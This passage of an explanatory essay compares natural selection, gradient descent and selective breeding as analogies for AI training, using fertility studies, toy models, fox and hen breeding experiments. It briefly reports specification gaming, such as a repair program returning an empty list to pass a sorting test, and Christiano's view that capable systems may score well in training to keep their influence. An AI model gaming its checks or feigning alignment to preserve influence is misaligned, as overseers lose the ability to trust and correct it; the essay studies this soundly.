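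He concludes that theory alone may never yield a universal rule about what selection maximizes. He suggests that biologists work out the conditions under which selection leads to well-designed organisms, then check whether those conditions held for particular traits. On this view, biologists would have to establish an as-if goal case by case, and a low human birth rate wouldn't contradict any law of evolution, since no law requires people to maximize their fitness.

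### How humans score

Measured by the total number of copies, humans are still doing very well. The United Nations (2024) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and expects it to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth is slowing because women are having fewer children. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a global fertility rate of 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* (2024), the rate in more than half of all countries and areas is below 2.1, roughly what a rich country needs to keep its population stable.

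The decline may be further along than the United Nations expects. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that world fertility has probably fallen below the replacement rate (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, 2026). They put that rate at about 2.20 births per woman because more children die young in poor countries (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. A shrinking population would lower Cannell's score, but it would have to shrink for a very long time before humans were no more numerous than other apes.

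If the measure is a gene's share of the gene pool, these figures are almost uninformative. The shares of all the variants of a gene add up to 100% whether there are 8 billion people or 8,000, so particular variants and the people who carry them can do well or badly by this measure, but humanity as a whole can't. To judge a person's conduct, we have to compare it with what the person could have done instead.

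That comparison is harder than it looks, because having more children does not always mean having more descendants. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an animal that bred at the maximum possible rate would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited food, time and money, so the more children they have, the less each one gets. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of such a trade-off in church records of three generations of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns. People in rich countries who have two children and pay for their education may be doing what is best for their genes in the long run.

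Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants to the end of 2009. For every living descendant, they estimated how many more children that person would have and multiplied the number by the descendant's relatedness to the original member of the study. A grandchild expected to have one more child, for example, added 0.25 to a grandparent's score. They used the total as an estimate of the original member's long-term fitness.

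People in the study had 1.7 children on average. If small families were a good long-term strategy, fitness should have peaked at some moderate number of children and fallen beyond it. Goodman and colleagues instead found that estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children, with a correlation of 0.84. This held across the whole range of family sizes and among both richer and poorer families.

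People who grew up with few siblings got better marks at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more, and some of these benefits reached their grandchildren. But the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive, marry or have children, apart from a few differences in the first generation. Parents who limited their families appear to have had fewer descendants but raised their status.

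The straight line is more informative than the high correlation, because nobody can have grandchildren without first having children. But the study can't show what would have happened if a particular couple with two children had had four, since couples who chose large families may have differed in other ways. It also covers only one generation in one part of a country with a generous welfare state, and it contains no genetic data. Still, it is good evidence that these Swedes, on average, did not have the number of children that would have left them the most descendants.

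Goodman and colleagues discuss an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan that closely resembles the story of the sweetness-seekers. For most of human history, people with more wealth and status had more surviving children, so selection favored people who strove for both and had only as many children as they could raise well. In modern societies nearly all children survive, and parents can spend almost unlimited amounts on education. People still strive for status, but it no longer brings them more descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists both this explanation and a simpler one, that modern contraception separated sex from reproduction. Neither treats low fertility as good for fitness.

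Foragers also limit their families, and this may serve their fitness much better. According to the review *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are many predators, and so conceive the next child later. If a short gap between births endangers the older child, a mother who waits may end up with more surviving children. Some of the infanticide that Sotala cites among the Ache and the Ayoreo could also have left parents with more surviving children. His figures can't show whether it did, because they cover infant deaths but not how many descendants the parents eventually had.

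Sotala may therefore be right that people today weigh children against other things much as their ancestors did, but that wouldn't show that their behavior serves fitness as well as it used to. The same priorities could have been close to the best available for a forager's fitness but be far from the best for a Swedish office worker's.

Sperm donation is the clearest example of an opportunity that people pass up. Suppose a man has two children and could have 50 more by donating sperm, with very little sacrifice. If he carries one copy of a gene variant, he passes on one copy on average, but could have passed on 26. TekhneMakre argues that if men were trying to spread their genes, many more of them would be eager to donate. Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate as much as possible for little or no pay, and to some who have committed serious crimes to father more children.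 TekhneMakre agrees that these men probably count as pursuing fitness but thinks there are very few of them, though neither writer gives any figures.

Not every man could have 50 additional children this way, because only so many women want a donor. If all men tried, the average would barely change. But if men cared about fitness above all, there would be long queues at sperm banks. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares concedes that perhaps no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since selection would already have made it. That is reasonable for the conditions in which people evolved, but sperm banks are too recent for selection to have adjusted people's desires to them.

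### Rules that fit the past equally well

People could agree that selection favors a larger share and still disagree about what counts as a copy. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* imagines evolution as a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards genes for their future copies. The commenter gives three versions of the reward that fit the history of life so far equally well. The three versions would give different rewards if people replaced their DNA with another molecule, or uploaded their minds and lived in simulations.

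| What the reward counts | People replace DNA with a molecule that works in the same way | People move into simulations that include their DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in physical DNA | None | None |
| Copies in physical DNA or accurately simulated DNA | None | Possibly very many |
| Copies in DNA or anything that works like it | Possibly very many | Possibly very many |

The list could go on indefinitely, and we could not determine from any fossil or genome which version is correct. Selection never favored DNA over a substitute, or a substitute over DNA, because there were no substitutes. A machine-learning loss, by contrast, is a written formula, and a developer can often calculate its value even in circumstances that never came up in training.

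This is a problem for anyone who uses such futures to show how far people would depart from selection's goal. In the thought experiment from the 2025 book's supplement, molecular machinery replaces a child's DNA. If that machinery copied the same genetic information, the parents would have given up every copy of their genes by the first rule in the table, but none by the third.

Cannell also objects that these futures are not evidence because none of them has happened, and that it is circular to argue that AI will probably destroy us by assuming that our own species will come to a bad end. TekhneMakre answers that what people say and feel about the future is already evidence of what they want. TekhneMakre hopes to help end the era in which making more DNA matters, and is repelled by the idea of a humanity made up only of TekhneMakre's copies. Cannell is right that we can't count an outcome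 before it occurs, but TekhneMakre is also right that the current human population is poor evidence of what humans want. People developed agriculture and medicine for their own reasons, and population growth was partly a side effect.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had given up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution doesn't have preferences about the long-run future the way people do. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for a mind that tries to achieve something other than what it was selected for. The term doesn't require the selecting process to have a goal, and TekhneMakre thinks the original argument about AI is better when stated this way.

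The existence claim doesn't depend on which as-if goal we choose, because people don't generally pursue any of them. Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would, though accepting would serve any of these goals very well. Cannell objects that many people have wanted descendants above all, such as an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. But the existence claim requires only one person who could have children and decides not to.

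How far humans have departed from selection's goal does depend on which goal is ascribed to it. Humans have not departed from a goal of making as many copies as possible, at least not yet. Many individuals do depart from the goal of increasing their genes' share, but the Swedish study suggests that the typical departure is moderate, since most people still have children. The commenter who listed the three rewards notes that people could have ended up much further from this goal, not caring about their children or relatives at all, or much closer to it, with men spending their life savings to donate sperm.

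As the same commenter points out, Cannell's optimism also depends on assuming that a system that wants something closely related to its reward will produce a lot of what the reward measures. The commenter thinks this holds in some cases and fails badly in others, especially once a system is powerful enough to remake its surroundings. We can't tell from the human record which kind of case AI will be, so the commenter doesn't regard evolution as useful evidence of how likely training is to fail catastrophically, and would want to know much more about the particular learning algorithm.

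The as-if goals ascribed to selection are therefore too loosely defined to support a claim that people have departed very far from "what evolution wanted". A defensible claim about how far they have departed must name the quantity it measures and the alternative it compares people's conduct with. "People in rich countries leave fewer descendants than they could" does both and is probably true, but it is much weaker than the claim that an AI system's future would contain almost nothing its developers valued.

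## Natural selection and gradient descent tested for correction towards a target

An as-if goal is only a way of describing natural selection, but selection might also have a target, meaning an outcome it corrects itself towards. By the cybernetic criteria, a process has a target if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points (plasticity) and gets back on course after a disturbance (persistence). Sotala contrasts selection with training, which he thinks favors the same thing throughout. If the contrast is as sharp as he suggests, gradient descent should pass both tests and selection should fail them. We can check this by hand on small versions of both processes.

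### Gradient descent on a simple loss

Suppose again that a network has one parameter $x$ and the loss $(x-3)^2$, and that the step size is 0.1. The slope of the loss is $2(x-3)$, so

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.1 \times 2(x-3)$$

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. From 0, the parameter moves to 0.6 and then 1.08. After 20 steps, it is at about 2.97 if it started at 0 and about 3.08 if it started at 10. If someone sets it to 5 after it has settled, the next two values are 4.6 and 4.28. Gradient descent therefore shows both plasticity and persistence here. The correction also grows with the error. For example, a parameter at 5 moves by 0.4 in one step, and a parameter at 13 moves by 2.

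Gradient descent doesn't always correct towards the lowest loss. With a step size of 1.1, the parameter overshoots by more each time, going from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.32, then to 8.18, like the overcorrecting machines that Rosenblueth and colleagues describe. If the loss has two valleys, gradient descent with small steps settles in whichever one it starts in, even if the other is deeper.

The formula for this loss contains the number 3, so the target is written down. Nobody knows in advance where the parameters of a real network should end up, but when developers train a network on labeled pictures, they write down the outputs they want. The computer compares the network's outputs with the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference, which is negative feedback in much the same sense as a thermostat's.

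### Selection in a steady environment

Now suppose that animals reproduce alone and carry one of two variants of a gene. Carriers of A have a fitness of 1.1 and carriers of B have a fitness of 1.0. If $p$ is the share of animals carrying A, the share in the next generation is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1.1p}{1.1p + 1.0(1-p)}$$

If the share of A carriers starts at 0.1, it is 0.11/1.01, or about 0.109, in the next generation. It reaches about half after 23 generations and more than 99% after 72. If a flood then kills enough carriers to return their share to 10%, it rises again in the same way. The share moves towards 100% from any starting point above zero, and it resumes that course after a disturbance.

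The correction isn't proportional to the error, however. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the same rule as a change per generation, with $s$ for the fitness advantage (here 0.1):

$$\Delta p = \frac{sp(1-p)}{1+sp}$$

The share of A rises by 0.9 percentage points when it is 10%, by 2.4 points when it is 50% and by only 0.09 points when it is 99%. Change is slow when A is rare, even though the share is then furthest from its endpoint of 100%. If the flood kills every carrier of A, the share stays at zero until a mutation produces A again, whereas gradient descent would bring the parameter back to 3 from any value.

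The two processes look more alike when a trait varies by degrees. Biologists often use an equation by Russell Lande for such traits, which Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls "literally gradient ascent":

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average value of the trait, $G$ is the amount of heritable variation in it and $\bar{W}$ is the population's average fitness. Suppose the best length for fur is 3 centimeters, because animals with shorter fur get cold and animals with longer fur overheat. If $\ln \bar{W} = -(\bar{z}-3)^2$ and $G$ stays at 0.1, a population that starts hairless will have an average fur length of 0.6 centimeters after one generation and 1.08 after two. If the average starts at 5 centimeters, it will fall to 4.6 after one generation. The numbers are the same as for the network's parameter.

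Nothing in this population stores the number 3 or measures how far the average is from it. Some animals freeze, others overheat, and the rest have young. Someone who thinks a target requires an error signal will therefore say that the fur has no target. McShea, who allows the guidance to come from the surroundings, would say that it has one. They would also disagree about a ball in a bowl, which returns to the bottom although nothing measures its distance from there.

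Selection may also fail to reach a good outcome because no workable route leads to it. Arthur illustrates this with a puzzle in which a player changes HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. The player can go through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, but some pairs of words have no such route between them. In evolution, every step must be an animal that can survive and breed, so selection can reach an outcome only from starting points connected to it by a chain of such animals.

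### Cycles without a resting point

An animal's rivals are part of its environment, so its environment can change even when the climate is constant. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types with different throat colors. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely, which keeps out yellow males. Yellow males look like females and sneak matings in the territories of orange males, who have too many females to guard. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that, over a six-year field study, the three types had taken turns becoming more common and then less common. Each type could spread when it was rare, but once it was common, another type began to replace it.

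In a simple model, each type's fitness is 1, plus half the share of the type it beats, minus half the share of the type that beats it. If 60% of males are orange, 20% blue and 20% yellow, orange males have a fitness of 1.0, blue males 0.8 and yellow males 1.2.

| Generation | Orange | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 39% | 10% | 51% |
| 9 | 13% | 18% | 69% |
| 13 | 6% | 48% | 46% |
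| 18 | 13% | 79% | 8% |
| 23 | 53% | 45% | 2% |

The average fitness is exactly 1 in every generation, so selection makes the lizards no better at reproducing. The proportions would stay constant if each type made up exactly a third of the population, but any departure from equal thirds grows as the proportions cycle around that point. A process with equal thirds as its target would shrink those departures. The toxin-making bacteria that Sotala describes cycle for a similar reason.

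Sometimes, though, selection corrects itself more like a thermostat does, because a variant's success depends on its rivals. Arthur discusses W. D. Hamilton's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 100 young. Every youngster has one father and one mother, so males average 5 young each and females 1.25. Parents who had sons will have more grandchildren than parents who had daughters, so variants that make parents produce sons will spread. If there are 60 males and 40 females, males average 1.67 young each and females 2.5, so variants that make parents produce daughters will spread instead.

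This is negative feedback, because the current sex ratio determines which way selection pushes. It is probably the best evidence that selection can have a target, but that target isn't high fitness for the population. In a species whose males do nothing but mate, a population with 20 males and 80 females could produce far more young than one with 50 of each, but selection would still move it towards equal numbers.

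### Whether selection is correcting low human fertility

The sex ratio and the best fur length are targets for particular traits, but the argument about AI concerns reproduction in general. A more relevant test is whether selection is correcting the low birth rates of modern societies. One commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* expects that if present conditions lasted for enough millennia, men would gradually be born with a "baby-lust" and flock to sperm banks.

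There is some genetic evidence of selection on fertility today. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported on a genetic score that adds up many variants, each weakly associated with how much education people get. Icelanders with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the education people had received, so time spent studying doesn't fully explain it. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

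At that rate, the average would take about a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation (roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people). The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues estimated that the full influence could be declining two to three times as fast. This is quick for evolution, but average fertility around the world fell by about a third in little more than thirty years.

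The two-variant equation gives a similar sense of the time required. If a variant gave its carriers 10% more children, it would take 23 generations, or about 700 years, to go from 10% of the population to half. If it gave them 1% more, it would take 221 generations, or more than 6,000 years. Contraceptives, schools and wages would have changed many times by then.

The Icelandic study shows that variants associated with having fewer children are becoming rarer, but this does not mean that selection is responding to low fertility. Selection favors the more fertile variant equally strongly whether people have six children on average or one, as long as the relative difference is the same. If we halve both fitnesses in the two-variant equation, to 0.55 and 0.5, the next share of A is still 0.109. A thermostat, by contrast, runs the heating for longer when the room is colder. If selection eventually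 brought birth rates back up, it would be because more fertile families had left more descendants all along, not because anything had detected that birth rates were low.

### Doubts about gradient descent

One of Sotala's readers doubted that the loss is any more real an objective than fitness, because each step of stochastic gradient descent follows only the slope of the loss on the current batch of data.

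Suppose the data consist of two examples, with loss $(x-1)^2$ on one and $(x-5)^2$ on the other, so the average loss is lowest at 3. If each step uses one example chosen at random, with a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter at 3 moves to either 2.6 or 3.4. It never settles, because every step is towards 1 or 5. But the two moves from 3 cancel out on average, and from 10 either example would bring the parameter down. As long as the batches come from the same collection of data, the noise keeps the parameter moving around 3 without removing the correction towards it. Similarly, a mix of cold and mild winters need not stop selection from keeping fur near the length that is best on average.

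The target does move if the data change permanently. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes how a network that learns one task and then trains only on another loses its ability to do the first. The network has the capacity for both tasks, because it can learn them if the examples are mixed. In the example above, training on the second example alone would move the parameter to 5, and nothing would pull it back towards 3. Gradient descent is persistent only relative to the data developers currently supply. A commenter on Sotala's essay notes that a species that lives in the cold for long enough will likewise lose its adaptations to heat.

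Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because developers supply a reward rather than the correct output, and in REINFORCE that reward only sets the size of each update. A commenter on Sotala's essay made this point and added that most of the information in training comes from the actions a network happened to take. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* had made a related argument, which he later said concerns methods such as REINFORCE.

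Suppose a network chooses between a left button with a reward of 2 and a right button with a reward of 1. One parameter controls how often it presses left, and it currently presses each button half the time. With a step size of 0.1, pressing left raises the parameter by 0.1, while pressing right lowers it by 0.05. Every press makes the same press more likely, and no adjustment involves a comparison with the best possible reward. Yet the parameter rises by 0.025 on average, so the network gradually comes to press left. If someone reset it to press right 80% of the time, it would still drift back towards the left on average.

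So reward can be only a multiplier in each update while the whole process corrects itself towards higher reward. The correction fails if the network stops pressing left altogether, because it then gets no rewards for pressing left. Similarly, a variant that has died out can't spread, however useful it would be.

Turner's essay is mainly about what the trained network pursues. He calls a system a reward optimizer if, for example, it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. A network could press the left button every time without being a reward optimizer in this sense. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a "success metric", which determines what a system learns to pursue, from "target states", which are what it then pursues. de Font Reaulx finds a similar tension in explanations of natural agents that use reward both as a learning signal and as what the agent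 is trying to achieve. If training has a target, it is a high score on the success metric, and the network's own target states may be different.

A computer uses the formula for the loss to calculate each adjustment, whereas birds would eat the same moths if nobody ever calculated fitness. This difference matters to whether the loss is a more real objective than fitness. But persistence and plasticity concern what a process does, and a process that never calculates a slope can behave as if it had.

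### Random mutation that behaves like gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of mutation and selection behaves this way. They start with a single neural network and make a small random change to every parameter. If the change lowers the loss, they keep it. If it raises the loss by $\Delta U$, they keep it with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, where a larger $\beta$ means stricter selection. Then they repeat the process. As the mutations become very small, the parameters follow

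$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla U + \text{noise}$$

Here $U$ is the loss and $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with random noise and a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

Suppose that, with the toy loss, $\beta$ is 1 and each mutation moves the parameter up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. When the parameter is at 0, a move up lowers the loss, so the procedure always keeps it. A move down raises the loss by 0.0601, so the procedure keeps it about 94% of the time. The parameter therefore moves up by about 0.00029 per mutation on average. At 2, where the slope is a third as steep, the average move is about 0.00010. The average movement is proportional to the slope because the procedure rejects harmful mutations more often where the slope is steeper.

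Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result on networks learning to reproduce a wave-shaped curve, this time keeping only mutations that didn't raise the loss. This stricter rule makes the network follow the direction of the slope at a speed that doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. The average of 100 runs of a network with 7,489 parameters was almost exactly the network that the matching form of gradient descent produced. Individual runs varied around that average, and the match got worse with larger mutations.

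The proof covers one network at a time and requires the mutations to be tiny and the loss to be a fixed function of the parameters. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as those that alter a network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Animals have rivals, mates and changing environments, so the result doesn't show that human evolution was gradient descent.

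Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) later brought the result closer to biology in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*. They start from a model biologists use, in which selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one is tested separately. Their procedure tries many random changes to a network and keeps the best. They prove that its steps approach those of stochastic gradient descent as the steps get smaller and the number of changes tried goes to infinity.

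The second condition is very hard to meet. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for how likely a random change is to point in roughly the right direction. With three parameters, a quarter of all changes are within 60 degrees of the steepest direction, but with a thousand parameters, the fraction is about one in $10^{64}$. Random mutation can still make progress, because about half of all very small changes help a little, but it makes far less progress per attempt than a method that calculates the slope.

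Grimmer objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their rule for which mutations to keep from physics, where $\beta$ is inverse temperature, and that biologists have no reason to describe chance in evolution as heat. He derives stochastic gradient descent from population genetics instead. In his account, a population's variation acts as the step size, and the algorithm faithfully simulates an evolving population if random noise of a particular form is added. This holds for organisms that reproduce asexually and whose genes can vary continuously. Human genes don't vary continuously, and sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation.

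If we judge by behavior, these results show that the slope calculation in gradient descent isn't enough to give it a target that blind mutation with selection lacks. Where the conditions hold, both processes head for the same place from the same starting points and recover from the same disturbances. An argument that only gradient descent has a target has to rely on the conditions that nature doesn't meet, or on the claim that having a target requires representing the error.

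### Gradient descent as a kind of selection

Arthur goes further and classifies stochastic gradient descent as a form of what he calls cumulative selection. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. A population isn't necessary. For example, someone opening a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters could spin the first wheel at random, once a second, until it showed the right letter, then move on to the next. This would take about ten minutes, while spinning all the wheels together until every letter was right at once would take around $10^{25}$ years. Natural selection meets Arthur's conditions, but an ordinary sieve does not, because it generates no new variation.

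Arthur thinks a neural network in training meets them too. Its parameters change at every step, and they change less when the loss is low, because the slope is usually gentler there. In the toy example, the parameter moves by 0.6 when it is at 0 but only by 0.02 when it is at 2.9, so good states last longer than bad ones. Arthur acknowledges the objection that these changes are not completely random, since the slope steers them. He thinks including such biased searches does little harm, and compares them to breeding domestic animals.

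The objection seems more serious than that. Cumulative selection is supposed to explain how a system can improve without anything pointing it in the right direction. Bad states don't last, so the system keeps changing until it happens to reach a better one. In the toy example nothing is random, and the parameter approaches 3 because each step points there. A state can also last without being good. Without noise, a parameter at the top of a hill in the loss would stay there, because the slope is zero.

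Arthur's classification doesn't settle whether gradient descent or natural selection has a target. He says he isn't claiming that evolution searches for a specific target, although his lock has one. Both processes could be cumulative selection even if only one of them corrects an error, just as guided and unguided torpedoes are both torpedoes.

### Verdicts

Whether a process passes depends on the outcome we test it for and on whether we require feedback.

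| Criterion | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Passes within one valley of the loss | Passes in a steady environment, if the variants exist and there is a workable route |
| Persistence | Passes while the data stay the same | Passes for some traits in a steady environment; fails when variants replace each other in cycles |
| Feedback from an error | Passes when the loss compares outputs with correct answers; disputed when there is only a reward | Usually fails; passes for the sex ratio, though nothing stores the target |
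| Correction towards its general criterion | Passes for low loss on the current collection of data | Fails for average fitness; does not apply to leaving more copies than rivals |

The last criterion separates the two processes most clearly. A network can reach low loss, lose it and regain it. But leaving more copies than rivals can't be a condition of a whole population, because whenever one variant does better relative to its rivals, those rivals do worse relative to it. Selection therefore has no such condition to restore after a disturbance.

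McShea would probably object that this test is too strict, since an evolving lineage can be guided by its surroundings without having a final state to reach. He would count selection as goal-directed to some degree, while most of those who require an error signal would not. On either view, gradient descent more plausibly has a target than selection does, but this difference depends heavily on developers keeping the data and the loss fixed.

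## Selective breeding, where a goal is added to selection

Natural selection and gradient descent differ in so many ways that we can't learn how much a goal matters by comparing them. Selective breeding is a better test because genes vary and pass to offspring as they do in the wild, but a person with a goal, like Sotala's imaginary moth breeder, decides which animals reproduce. If breeders still get animals with aims they didn't want, then such aims don't depend on selection lacking a goal. If the unwanted aims largely disappear, critics of the evolution analogy can argue that human evolution is weak evidence about a process that somebody directs.

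Breeding experiments show the combined effect of a goal and the choices that come with it, not the effect of the goal alone. Wanting tame foxes affects the foxes only if the breeder acts on it, such as by choosing how to measure tameness or changing the measure when it gives bad results.

### Christiano's analogy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for the breeding analogy in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. He imagines a program that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction). He expects these people would probably stay friendly and corrigible across the whole range of current human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the program carefully,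 he finds it plausible that it would fail only far beyond current human abilities.

Christiano gives little argument for this, and he describes the conclusion as tentative. He disagrees with the difficulty claim but accepts much of what the evolution analogy is supposed to show. He agrees that training a system to maximize a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He even thinks a very wide range of motives would lead a sufficiently capable system to score well in training, because scoring well helps it keep its influence.

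One reason to expect breeding to go better than human evolution is that friendliness is an easier target than a concern for inclusive fitness. Early humans could not perceive their fitness, but a domestic animal meets people every day and can come to like them without needing any abstract ideas.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay replying to the 2025 book, makes a similar case with dogs. Breeders choose the environments in which their dogs must do well, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But nobody kept records for most of the thousands of years in which dogs became tame, and we know much more about how foxes became tame.

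### Foxes bred for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, starting with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the test used to select them. Every month, from the age of one month to six or seven months, an experimenter offers each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reach sexual maturity, those that flee or bite score worst, and those that wag their tails and whine at the experimenters score best. In the years before the paper, the experimenters let only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed.

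The researchers didn't train the foxes, and most of them lived in cages with little human contact. To separate the effects of genes and upbringing, they gave newborn pups to other mothers and transplanted embryos between tame and less tame females. They estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter.

In the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, so the researchers added a new top class, the "domesticated elite". The elite were 2% of the foxes at first, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that they made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% of the population by 1999.

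The foxes became famous partly for changes that nobody had selected for. Some had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, like many domestic animals. Belyaev thought selection for tameness altered the foxes' hormones and so how their bodies developed. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argue that this conclusion goes too far. The foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island had been breeding since the late nineteenth century, and white patches and floppy ears already occurred there. White patches were more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones (12% against 1%), but ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both (0.23% against 0.17%). Both populations also descended from so few animals that chance alone could explain large differences between them. *Defining the Domestication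 Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of these points about the foxes' origins but says that Lord and colleagues set too strict a standard for what counts as a trait of domestication.

This dispute doesn't affect the finding that the foxes became tamer. But the result is less impressive because the Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and Belyaev favored calm animals when he chose his founders. The experiment shows that a breeder can quickly make an existing disposition much more common, but it is weaker evidence that a breeder could create a new one. According to the essay on dogs, AI developers may be in a better position here, because language models learn concepts such as human welfare from text, while no genome contains an idea of what people want from a companion, though a system can have such a concept without being motivated by it.

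It is also unclear exactly what the tame foxes want. Trut reports that pups tested in groups snarl fiercely at one another as they compete for the handler's attention. A fox that craved attention could get the same score as one that cared about the handler's welfare, a difference that hardly matters to a fur farm. Similarly, a network that seeks red things can get the same score as one that seeks doors.

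### Hens and their cage mates

Hens that share a cage sometimes peck one another to death, and choosing the best layers as parents can make this worse. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, explain why with a formula for the total effect of a hen's genes:

$$A_T = A_D + (n-1)A_S$$

Here $A_D$ is the effect of her genes on her own performance, $A_S$ is their effect on each cage mate and $n$ is the number of hens in the cage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gene for bullying lets a hen lay 20 more eggs a year but makes each of her eight cage mates lay 5 fewer. The total effect is 20 − 8 × 5 = −20 eggs a year. In a mixed cage the bullies lay the most, so a breeder who picks the best layers will pick bullies. Once every hen is a bully, each lays 20 fewer eggs a year than if none were.

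Something like this happened in an experiment on Japanese quail, described in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*. Researchers selected two lines for weight at six weeks while restricting the birds' food. In one line, they accounted for each bird's genetic effect on its cage mates, and average weight rose by about half a gram per hatch over 23 rounds of selection. In the other, they considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and the birds got no heavier and more of them died.

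In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which he housed hens that had the same father together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation.

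Because the unselected hens lived alone, we can't tell from them whether shared cages became safer for some other reason. That is a real possibility, since Ellen and colleagues mention a 20% difference in survival between hens of the same generation kept at two locations. Researchers later removed most of this doubt by comparing three kinds of hen with untrimmed beaks in 12-bird cages, as Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) report in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*.

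| Hens | How breeders had selected their ancestors | Deaths by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
| Group-selected line | By the performance of whole cages | 20% |
| Control line | No selection during the experiment | 54% |
| Commercial line | By individual productivity in single-bird cages | 89% |

When each hen had a cage to herself, the commercial hens laid the most eggs. In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens did.

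The commercial breeders had a goal, and their hens did very well on the measure they used. But the hens were measured alone in cages, where they had no other birds to peck, so the breeders had no reason to reject violent ones. The 89% figure also exaggerates the practical problem, because egg producers normally trim hens' beaks and dim the lights to prevent such deaths. And the pecking may be a bad habit rather than the pursuit of an aim. Still, directed selection produced harmful behavior in new conditions, much as undirected selection can.

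The critics can also cite these results in their favor. Muir saw the problem, changed the measure and, within a few generations, had hens that were far more peaceful. Natural selection could not have done this deliberately. The group-selected line therefore suggests that the goal helped because it gave someone a reason to look for unwanted results and correct them.

Correction can be slow when the evidence arrives late. Ellen and colleagues describe a trial at a commercial breeding company, where researchers selected hens by how long their caged relatives survived. They had to choose parents before many of the relatives had died, so selection was weak. Compared with unselected hens, the selected ones lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth.

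### Programs that met the measure and missed the purpose

Researchers also breed computer programs, by copying the ones that score best on some measure and adding random changes. In 2020 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected stories of such experiments in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for how fast they moved, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which counted as moving quickly. In another, a program meant to repair faulty list-sorting software produced software that always returned an empty list. This passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

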